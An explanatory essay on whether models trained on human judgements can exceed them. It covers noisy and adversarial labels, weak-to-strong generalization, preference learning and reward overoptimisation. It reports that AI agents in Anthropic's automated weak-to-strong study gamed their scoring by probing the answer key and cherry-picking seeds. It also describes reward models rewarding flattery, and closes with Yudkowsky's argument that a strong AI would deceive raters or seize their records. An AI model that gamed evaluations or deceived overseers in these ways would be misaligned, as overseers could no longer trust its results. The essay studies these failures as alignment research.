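Claims that a model beats humans often leave out which humans. Cunningham distinguishes four standards, all measured by squared error. Suppose Ann and Ben estimate two quantities. On the first, Ann is exactly right and Ben is 10 too high. On the second, Ann is 6 too high and Ben is 2 too low.

| Standard | What the model has to match or beat | Error to match or beat |
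|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of people's errors | 35 |
| Medium | The error of people's average answer | 14.5 |
| Strong | The error of the best person overall (Ann) | 18 |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever is best on each question | 2 |

In this case, averaging their answers is more accurate than using Ann's alone. If Ben had been 2 too high on the second question instead of 2 too low, he would have been just as accurate, but his mistake would have gone in the same direction as Ann's. The error of the average answer would then have been 20.5, and Ann would have been better off ignoring him.

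Cunningham argues that imitation can easily reach the first three standards by reducing noise and combining expertise. The super-strong standard needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. Two of the three chess models met the strong standard because they were rated higher than any player in their data. Meeting it didn't require them to find a better move in each position than anyone in the data would have found.

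### What a vote does to a shared error

Take 101 people who answer yes-or-no questions independently, each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that one question in ten is misleading, and only 40% of people get it right. On those questions the majority is right about 2% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer is therefore right on

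$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 2\% \approx 88\%$$

of all questions, compared with 58% for an individual. By any overall measure it is far better than the people it learned from, and it would remain better until misleading questions made up half the total. But on the misleading questions it has gone from 40% to 2%.

The mix of mistakes also changes. In a hundred questions, an individual makes 42 mistakes, 6 of them on misleading questions. The model makes about 12, nearly 10 of them on misleading questions. Someone who consults the model will encounter far fewer mistakes than before, but she will be badly placed to notice them, because most will be ones she is inclined to make herself. If the developers test the model against the majority's answers, it will get a perfect score despite these mistakes.

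Learning theory has a precise version of this contrast. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whom her colleagues have already searched. The searches sometimes give the wrong result, by chance, with the same probability $\eta$ for every traveller. She considers many possible rules and counts how often each one disagrees with the search results. A rule that is wrong about a share $d$ of travellers disagrees with the results at a rate of

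$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The first term on the left covers travellers whom the rule gets wrong and the search gets right, and the second covers the reverse. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the expression is smallest when $d$ is zero, so the true rule disagrees least with the search results. If 40% of the results are wrong, the true rule disagrees with 40% of them, and a rule that is wrong about one traveller in ten disagrees with 42%. With enough travellers, the officer can tell the two rules apart. She needs ever more travellers as $\eta$ approaches one half, where the results carry no information.

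The result is very different if somebody chooses the errors to mislead the officer. Suppose one in nine genuine travellers carries a guitar case, and all of those who do are smugglers. A corrupt colleague controls 10% of her examples and fills them with innocent people carrying guitar cases. Guitar-carrying smugglers make up a ninth of the remaining 90%, or 10% of the total, so the officer sees equal numbers of guilty and innocent guitar carriers. She would see the same thing if the genuine carriers were innocent and the colleague had supplied the guilty ones. Whichever rule she adopts could therefore be wrong for 11% of genuine travellers.

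Angluin and Laird report that Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved this limit for a very wide range of problems. If an adversary controls a share $\eta$ of the examples, no method can guarantee an error below about $\eta/(1-\eta)$. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that the limit holds however many examples the learner has. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) presents the same contrast as the standard picture, in which learners can overcome random noise at rates below one half, but the rate of adversarial noise limits how low their error can go.

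Most people aren't trying to mislead a model, so the adversarial limit is too pessimistic as a forecast. But the hopeful theorem doesn't apply to them either, because it requires the chance of error to be the same for every question. In the example with 101 voters, only 42% of all answers are wrong, but the model still fails on the tenth of the questions that are misleading. The chance of error on those is 60%, so the answers are evidence for the wrong conclusion, and more answers make that evidence stronger.

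### Going beyond human judgement about values

A model may not be able to surpass people on questions of value the way it can at chess. Cunningham points out that on some tasks human judgement defines success. A sentence means what people take it to mean, and a content moderator is right if she agrees with a majority of paid raters or with the considered view of a senior employee. On such tasks a model can improve on people only by being more consistent, or by matching experts where most people are amateurs.

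Alignment as defined here depends on what people would judge when they are informed and have thought it over. Most people's first answers to a moral question can fall short of that, so a model that imitates them has room to do better. If a good answer were defined as the one most people give when asked, no model could do better than copying the majority.

Some of the improvement would come from leaving out people's occasional lapses. A nurse may be patient with a confused man in the morning and curt with him at the end of a double shift. If most nurses are patient most of the time, a model that always does the most likely thing will be patient every time. The same mechanism makes common bad habits worse. If six in ten employees would add a little to an expenses claim, the model always will, which makes it more dishonest about expenses than the average employee. Many of those employees would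 say that padding a claim is wrong, so a model that learned from what people approve of could do better than one that learned from what they do.

That remedy fails where most people both do something and approve of it. For long periods, most of what was published in slave-owning societies accepted slavery. A model trained on that writing and set to give its most likely answer would have defended slavery more reliably than the average author did. Skill selection wouldn't have helped, because it works only when the people who understand a question best write the most about it. Enslaved people understood slavery better than anyone, but laws and owners kept most of them from learning to read and write.

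Generalization is more promising. If one writer argues that what matters morally is whether a creature can suffer, and another, with no interest in ethics, reports evidence that crabs feel pain, a model could combine the two and conclude that boiling crabs alive is wrong, even though neither writer said so. Much human moral argument works this way. But this effect was the weakest in Abreu and colleagues' experiments. Those researchers also had the correct answers, whereas here there may be nobody in the data who can confirm the conclusion, and a bad argument can combine two texts just as neatly as a good one.

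Better priors need a record of how things turned out, like the log of where Venus was seen, but nobody keeps a log of what was actually good. The closest thing is probably writing in which people look back on a decision and say whether they regret it. A model that predicted those later judgements well might give better advice than people give at the time, although people adjust their memories to suit what they chose.

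One obvious experiment is to show people a dilemma with two pieces of advice, one from a model and one from a person, and ask which is better without revealing who wrote which. A win for the model would matter because people who would otherwise ask a friend might get advice they find more thoughtful. But the comparison would be unfair if the human writers were aiming at something other than what the raters scored. Cunningham raises this possibility about research in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. An advice columnist would have the same disadvantage if she wrote to entertain her readers and the raters scored her for balance.

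Even a fair win would show only that the advice appeals to the people who rated it. The model might act differently when it faces the dilemma itself. The dispatching models that had learned to hire the cheap crew, for example, still endorsed the fair charter in conversation.

In a more informative version, researchers would ask the same people again after they had heard the best objections to each piece of advice and, where possible, after some of them had followed it. If the model's lead grew, that would be evidence of better judgement, but if it shrank, the model was probably just better at making advice sound good.

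## A student that knows more than its supervisor

Someone who rates a chatbot's medical advice may know far less medicine than the chatbot, which was trained on medical journals. Some of her ratings will be wrong, and training on them might teach the chatbot to repeat her mistakes. Or it might teach the chatbot only that she wants sound medical advice, leaving it to use what it learned from the journals to work out which advice is sound. In that case, the chatbot would do better than the rater without averaging anyone's opinions, because it already had the knowledge she lacked.

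### Small models in place of people

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure how far this happens. They were worried about future models that might, for example, write a million lines of code that no person could check. No such model existed, so they used a small model in place of the person and a large one in place of the future model, a set-up called weak-to-strong supervision.

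They fine-tuned the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for some task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned the large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best result they could expect from it. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

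If the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only imitated its supervisor would score 0, and one that did as well as the copy trained on correct labels would score 1. The PGR doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so accuracies of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language tests, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students almost always beat their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. For the largest student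 under the smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, and under a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of it than smaller ones. The third task was reward modeling, which meant predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred. The PGR on this task was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

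That last task is the closest of the three to alignment, and it had the worst results. Its "correct" labels were also human preferences. A PGR of 1 would have meant that the student predicted people's choices as well as a model trained on those choices directly, so it would have learned any mistakes that the raters shared.

### Two ways the experiment may be too easy

Burns and colleagues warn that their students had an advantage that future models may lack. The pretraining text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, so the student may have needed only a hint about which task to do. One of their checks supports this, since on many of the seven language tests it covered, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on correct labels. Pretraining text won't contain examples of something no person has ever done,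 so a supervisor may find it harder to bring out a model's ability to do it.

They also warn that a human supervisor's mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. GPT-4 had little reason to learn how its supervisor, a much smaller model, goes wrong, but a model that predicts human text has to predict human errors too. A future model will probably have a very good idea of how a human rater would judge an answer, and giving the rater's verdict instead of the right one could be the easiest way to fit her labels.

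Even in these favourable conditions, the students copied some errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tests, but finding the peak requires correct labels. More encouragingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

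### What the student keeps and what it filters out

A simple case shows how a student can improve on the labels it learns from. Suppose a rater makes two errors when scoring answers for honesty. She gives 2 points too many to answers in a confident tone and 2 too few to the rest. She also gives 1 point too many to long answers and 1 too few to short ones. Half of the answers are confident, half are long, and tone, length and honesty are unrelated to one another. Her average squared error is then $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$.

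Now suppose the student can represent the true score and the length of an answer, but not its tone. It fits her scores best by learning the true score plus her bias about length. This removes the squared error of 4 that comes from tone and leaves the squared error of 1 that comes from length. If the student can represent tone but not length, it is left with an error of 4. If it can represent both, it learns both biases and does no better than she does.

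Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training, and show that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

When the student can't represent tone, the misfit is 4 and the bound is $5 - 4 = 1$. The improvement comes from the part of the labels that the student fails to learn.

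The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The rules the student could learn can be pictured as points in a region that contains the truth, with the supervisor's rule somewhere outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. At that point, the angle between the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must be at least a right angle, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student even nearer to the supervisor. The squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

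This argument needs two assumptions. The student must be able to represent the truth, and any blend of two rules it could learn must also be a rule it could learn, so that the small step stays inside the region. The second assumption holds if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but not in general if it adjusts all the weights. The original proof is for numerical predictions with squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification.

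Charikar and colleagues tested the relation by predicting properties of molecules, such as how well they dissolve, and found that the gain roughly matched the misfit. They also ran simulations in which the better model supervised the worse one. There, the misfit measured how much worse the student was than its supervisor. A developer who sees only that the student and supervisor disagree can't tell which one is better.

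According to the theory, greater ability can both help and hurt a student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) adds the case where the student can't fully represent the truth. Suppose the supervisor has an error of 5, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student keeps 1 of the supervisor's 5, its total error is 3, which is an improvement. If it keeps 4, its total error is 6, and the developer would have done better to use the supervisor's answers. A more capable student can represent more of the truth, which reduces the error of 2, but it can also represent more of the supervisor's mistakes.

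### When a shortage of labels helps

A student can improve on its supervisor without being more capable than it. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that uses the same features and training rule as its supervisor. Both fit a linear formula with $p$ coefficients. The supervisor learns from correct answers with noise added, and the student learns only from $m$ examples the supervisor labelled.

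If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels determine every coefficient and the student copies its supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, many formulas fit, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest coefficients. This weakens everything the supervisor learned, but it mostly preserves what the supervisor learned along directions in which the examples vary a lot. It shrinks the rest more, and much of that was noise. So there can be a middle range of $m$ in which the student loses more noise than signal and beats its supervisor. With too few labels, it loses too much signal. If the examples vary equally in every direction, the student doesn't beat its supervisor at any $m$.

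These proofs cover linear regression and a related model with random features, but language models show a similar pattern. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. The fall in accuracy during OpenAI's training runs looks like the same effect. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for classification, that the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long.

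This kind of filter removes noise but can leave a consistent bias in place. If the rater favours a confident tone in every conversation, and tone varies a good deal between conversations, her bias is one of the strong patterns, and a student trained on few labels will learn it about as well as it learns the truth.

### Why some labels have to be correct

Li and Cai prove that, in general, a developer can't tell from the supervisors' labels which errors a student will keep, however many unlabelled examples she has. Their example has two supervisors and is easiest to follow as a disagreement between two raters.

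Answers can be direct or indirect, long or short, and humorous or serious, and these three traits are unrelated. Anne adds 2 points for directness, 1 for length and 1 for humour, and takes off the same amounts when they are absent. Clara also adds 1 for length, but she takes off 2 for directness and 1 for humour, and adds the same amounts when they are absent. The student can detect directness and length but not humour. In one possible world, directness makes an answer better by half a point and humour makes it better by one. In the other, they make it worse by the same amounts. Length makes no difference in either.

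| What makes an answer good | Student learns from | Rater's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being direct and humorous | Anne | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Being direct and humorous | Clara | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| Being indirect and serious | Anne | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| Being indirect and serious | Clara | 3.25 | 4.25 |

The developer sees the same answers, the same scores and the same trained students in both worlds. But in the first world, a student trained on Anne's scores does worse than the scores themselves, so she should use them as they are. In the second, the student improves on them. If she trains one student on a mixture, the best weights are 5/8 for Anne and 3/8 for Clara in the first world, and the reverse in the second. She can't work out which world she is in from more unlabelled answers.

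Comparing the raters doesn't expose their shared mistake either. Anne and Clara disagree about directness and humour, so the developer knows that at least one of them is wrong there. But both reward length by the same amount, so the length bonus cancels out when the developer subtracts one set of scores from the other.

An anchor, meaning a label known to be correct, solves the first problem. The true scores in the two worlds are exact opposites, so one correct score shows which world it is. A few more anchors would show that length doesn't matter. Even then, no weighting of Anne against Clara would remove the bias, because they have it equally. The developer would have to correct for length directly or find a rater who doesn't share the bias.

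Li and Cai also work out how many anchors a developer needs. When she is choosing weights, the number depends on how many differences between the supervisors' students remain unresolved, and there can be far fewer of these than features in a student. In one simulation, they looked for the number of anchors needed to tell, with 90% reliability, which supervisors in a set were worth training on. When the uncertainty about each supervisor was the same, about 100 were enough whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the uncertainties were unrelated, the number rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256, which is still small by the standards of post-training.

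They are less comforting for rare situations. If the developer picks 1,000 cases at random for experts to label as anchors, there is about a 90% chance that the set will miss a kind of case that comes up once in 10,000. A powerful system's worst failures might well happen in cases like that.

The exact results hold only for squared error and for a student that learns linearly, such as one that adjusts only its last layer. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. The negative point, that labels alone are consistent with more than one combination of truth and error, holds for any kind of student.

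### Learning which labels to trust

Anchors from a related task are sometimes enough. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to judge a supervisor's labels from the supervisor's internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. These activations may contain signs that an answer is wrong even when the model states it confidently. The network learned to recognize those signs from general-knowledge questions with known answers. The researchers then applied it to five other multiple-choice tests, without using the correct answers, and trained students only on the labels it rated most likely to be right. About 98% of those labels were correct.

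The supervisor, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 52.6% on the five tests. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 87.1% after training on the filtered labels and 87.0% after training on the same number of correct ones. The difference between filtered and correct labels was not significant in five of eight pairings of supervisor and student, and the filtered labels did significantly better in one.

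The same figures show a weakness of PGR. Before any training, the 14-billion-parameter student already scored 79.4%, which is a PGR of 0.78. Training on unfiltered labels raised its score to 86.0%, a PGR of 0.97. Most of that 0.97 therefore came from knowledge the student already had rather than from the supervision. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure gains from the untrained student's score. By that measure, the unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the available gain.

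The method worked less well when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. So the anchors can come from another test, but only a fairly similar one.

### Anthropic's automated search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in choosing the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments, share their findings on a forum and submit predictions for scoring. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

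Some of the agents' methods filter labels much as the theory would suggest. One, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data. A label fits well if the student could have predicted it from that representation and if similar examples have the same label. This should remove scattered mistakes. But if a supervisor always preferred the longer reply, its labels would be easy to predict and would match those of similar examples, so the method would probably keep that bias.

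The result of 0.97 also depended on an answer key. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit as many times as they liked, and every score gave them some information about those labels. Some agents changed the answer to one test question and learned the correct label from whether the score went up. Others tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and they recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

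The researchers did this with two of the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. Its code score was still twice that of the methods the researchers had tuned. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the results worse on code, probably because it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were poorer there.

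A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic describes the method used in that trial as the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78. It combines the supervisor's label with the student's own leaning, and on the production data that leaning was too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of questioning the model would have produced a clearer signal. So far, the 0.97 result has been shown for only one pair of small models.

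On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it bypassed the supervisor and told the student to pick that answer. On the code task, another agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. Anthropic disqualified both entries. They show again that a high PGR can come from something other than the supervision. A developer who relied on the score alone would have thought she had learned how a weak supervisor can guide a strong model.

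### What an anchor for good conduct would be

Chess puzzles and maths problems have answers that people can check. To apply these methods to values, a developer would need some examples of conduct that she knew to be good.

Honesty about facts is the easiest case. A developer can plant a bug in a program, ask a model to fix it, then run the tests herself and compare the results with the model's report. If the report says the bug is fixed but the tests fail, the report is false, even if it impressed a rater. Checks like this would expose a rater's bias toward a confident tone, because they don't depend on anyone's impression of the answer.

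No test can settle whether a piece of advice was kind or a compromise was fair. The best substitute is probably people's considered judgements. These would be slow and expensive to collect, but Li and Cai's results suggest that a few hundred could be worth having if the raters differ in only a few important ways. Their mathematics, though, assumes that these anchors are wrong only by chance. If careful people make the same mistake as hasty ones, as most educated people in slave-owning societies once did about slavery, their judgements would confirm the raters' error. Anchors from people with very different backgrounds would help, but only with mistakes that those people don't share.

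It is also unclear how well an anchor generalises. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their filter transferred between similar tests but worked less well in a new format. A filter that learned to recognise false statements in conversations might be of little use for judging an agent that has access to a company's bank account. Developers could build anchors for rare and dangerous situations instead of waiting for such situations to turn up in a random sample, but they can't safely stage the most serious ones.

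### Whether a strong model would filter human errors or learn them

According to the simple theory, a student learns any error that it can represent, and a large language model can represent human errors very well. It can write a flattering reply on request or predict that a reader will trust a confident one. If a rater rewards flattery, the model would be able to learn to flatter. The theory therefore suggests that a model learning values from people would copy more of their errors than the students in the experiments copied from their weak supervisors, whose mistakes were harder for them to represent.

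OpenAI's finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes seems to suggest the opposite, but it may depend on that same strangeness. In early experiments with artificial supervisors, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Their confidence term sometimes helped even when the errors were easy to imitate. It gives weight to the student's own leanings, which helps when those leanings are sounder than the labels. On questions of value, the student's leanings come largely from text by the same kind of people who rate it, so the term could also make the student more confident in a mistake it shares with its raters.

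There is still a case for optimism. The theory assumes that the student fits the labels as closely as it can, but a real model trains on limited data and starts with strong expectations. Human text contains the mistakes but also a great deal of criticism of them, such as explanations of what is wrong with flattery. So a pretrained model may represent both "what this rater would approve of" and "what is good for this person", which agree on most examples. For values, human knowledge in the pretraining text is less of a flaw in the experiment, because a future model will also have read people's moral judgements, at least about familiar situations.

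The examples where the two differ would determine which one the model learns. In the experiment with crews and voyages, 2% of contrary examples were enough to make the model mostly ignore the charter, which suggests that it doesn't take many. If a small share of bad examples can do that, a small share of anchors in the same kind of case might do the opposite. That would be very good news, but it's a guess, and raters who share a bias would keep supplying examples on the other side.

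Researchers could test this with people as the supervisors. They would choose questions with known answers where a confident tone misleads most raters, collect ratings of answers to those questions, and train students of increasing size on the ratings. If the larger students copied the raters' mistakes less often, as they did with the small models' mistakes, there would be some reason to expect strong models to avoid learning human errors. If they copied them more often, making models more capable would make the problem worse. A second round could add a few correct labels to measure how many are needed to correct what the students learned. The test would cover only errors that somebody can check, which leaves out many questions of value, but a model that learned its raters' mistakes on checkable questions would be unlikely to do better on the others.

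## Human judgement used as a score

A model trained to predict a rater's verdicts can learn her mistakes. Training a model to give answers that she would rate highly, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, can make its answers much better than any she could write herself, but it also rewards every answer that she would mistakenly rate too highly.

### Recognising good work and producing it

People can often recognise better work than they can produce. Cunningham compares this with the old finding that people are much better at recognising a word they have seen before than at recalling it. A model that imitates a person's demonstrations is trained to match what she can produce, while one trained on her ratings draws on what she can recognise, which may be much better. Cunningham illustrates how large this difference can be with image programs, which recognise what is in a picture about as well as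 an average person does but make new pictures far better than people can.

Ratings also take less of people's time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had non-experts compare pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. The comparisons covered less than 1% of what the program did, yet it learned the tasks without receiving the game's score.

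The advantage shrinks when judging the work is as hard as doing it. A person who can't fill in a tax return can't tell which of two completed returns is correct, and may well choose the neater one.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The method behind InstructGPT had its first big success two years earlier, on the narrower task of summarization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) started with models trained to imitate the summaries people write of their own Reddit posts.

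People then compared pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one, about 65,000 times in all.

The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. It gives each summary $y$ of a post $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Suppose two answers are equally honest, but one has a confident tone and seven raters in ten prefer it. The reward model fits their choices best by scoring the confident answer 0.85 points higher.

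Finally, the researchers adjusted the summarising model to maximise the average value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. Averaged over the model's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from where they began. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

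The confident tone becomes a problem in this last step. Three raters in ten preferred the plain answer, so a model that imitated the raters' choices would still write plainly some of the time. Maximising the score instead favours the tone that most raters preferred, and nearly every answer will have that tone if it adds little KL divergence.

The method worked very well on summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on ratings to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated those authors. A larger model trained on ratings did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but raters preferred its work about 65% of the time even after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length. So the models wrote better summaries than the people they had learned from, at least according to the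 raters who had trained them.

### Learning a goal from poor demonstrations

A developer can also infer a demonstrator's goal from her performance, then train a model to achieve it better than she did. Every method of this kind needs an extra assumption, because behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal.

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire proposed one in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). They describe behaviour by a list of features. For a driver, these might be avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making good time. They assume that her goal is a weighted sum of the features and that the developer knows which direction is good for each one, but not the weights. Their algorithm then looks for

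$$\max_{\pi} \min_{w} \; w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big)$$

where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the average features of a way of driving $\pi$, $\mu_E$ lists the demonstrator's, and $w$ is a set of weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The inner minimum picks the weights least favourable to the learner. Copying the demonstrator gives zero, so the best solution can't be worse than she is, whatever she cares about most. If she hits two cars per trip and often strays onto the verge, a policy that does neither and is just as quick beats her under any weights.

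The guarantee covers only the features on the list. If developers define good advice as accurate and polite but leave out whether the reader can act on it, they might get advice that is slightly more polite but that the reader can't use.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Daniel Brown and colleagues dropped the list of features. They ranked a set of poor demonstrations from worst to best, trained a network to give higher totals to the better ones, and had a program maximise the network's score. On Atari games and simulated robots, the program often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration. In a second version, which needed no one to rank the demonstrations, they trained a program to copy the demonstrator and added more and more random actions, assuming that more noise meant worse play.

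Both versions assume that whatever separates bad from mediocre also separates mediocre from excellent. This is often true in a video game, where going further along the track is always better. The assumption is less safe for conduct, because a model that extrapolates from letters ranked from rude to courteous could learn to grovel.

### What a high score is worth

Whether the score comes from ratings or from demonstrations, it will contain some error. In the simplest case, an answer's score $S$ is its true value $V$ plus an error $E$, where both are normally distributed with mean zero and neither depends on the other. The best estimate of $V$ from $S$ is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of $V$ and $S$ divided by the variance of $S$. Because the error is unrelated to the value, that covariance is just the variance of $V$, so

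$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(E)}$$

Suppose the true value has a variance of 64 and the error a variance of 36. Then, on average, 64% of any score is true value. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 25 on average, with 16 from value and 9 from error. With 1,000 answers, the top score will be about 32, with nearly 21 from value. The expected value of the chosen answer is always lower than its score, but choosing from more answers never reduces it.

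Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far this holds. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. Its scores counted as the true value, and it labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models. The researchers then had a language model write many answers to each prompt, kept the one that a small reward model scored highest, and looked up its true value. As they chose from larger sets, the true value first rose and then fell. It closely followed

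$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is not the penalty above). The true value peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ it is back where it started. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different shape but also turned down. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could push them further before the true value fell.

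The formula for independent errors can't produce that fall. Gao and colleagues think it happens mainly because optimisation leads to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same thing with human raters. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but with a lot of it, the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries people liked least, which were full of question marks and phrases such as "pls halp". No rater would have approved of these summaries, so showing them to raters would have produced the comparisons needed to correct the reward model's mistake.

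More comparisons help with this kind of error, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If comparisons are the limit, going from 600 of them to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. Their experiments, again with a large reward model in place of people, fitted this pattern closely. It still held when they added random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, which is what one would expect of errors that vary from one comparison to the next. They didn't test errors that all the labels share.

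### Errors a model can produce at will

The 64% in the example is based on the assumption that error occurs by chance in answers that somebody then chooses between. Training changes which answers the model writes, so it can also change how much error they contain.

Suppose a model giving advice can write up to 300 words. Every hundred words spent checking the facts adds 1 point to both the score and the true value, while every hundred words of reassurance adds 2 points to the score and nothing to the value. People usually mix the two equally, so a 100-word answer scores 1.5 and has a true value of 0.5, while a 300-word answer scores 4.5 and has a true value of 1.5. Among these answers, a higher score always means a better answer, so a developer who tested the score on them would find no problem. But the highest possible score, 6, goes to 300 words of reassurance, which have no value. The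 score's error depends on the true value here, because the model can increase the error by giving up value.

A second problem arises if the score can occasionally be wrong by an enormous amount. Suppose one answer in a million contains a trick that earns a million points. A model that learns to use the trick once in a thousand answers raises its average score by about 1,000, even though the other 999 answers are no better than before. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006, compared with about 0.19 for picking the better of two answers each time, so the penalty for moving away from the original model barely increases.

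*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen whenever errors are heavy-tailed (extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution). The average score can then grow without limit, with almost no KL divergence, while the true value stays the same. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit too.

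Kwa and colleagues also measured two reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for high-scoring nonsense and found only strings so improbable that using one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of 0.03 points. So the million-point trick doesn't seem to describe the reward models of that time. The example with reassurance may describe them quite well, since the paper notes that the assumption of independent errors seems to fail in practice.

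### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks errors of this kind make it fatal to train a sufficiently powerful AI on human ratings. He makes the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect such an AI to kill everyone, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings includes those errors. An AI that learned this predictor perfectly and maximised it would look for situations in which people give high ratings by mistake. As its abilities grew, it would start to create such situations itself, by deceiving the raters or taking control of whatever records their ratings.

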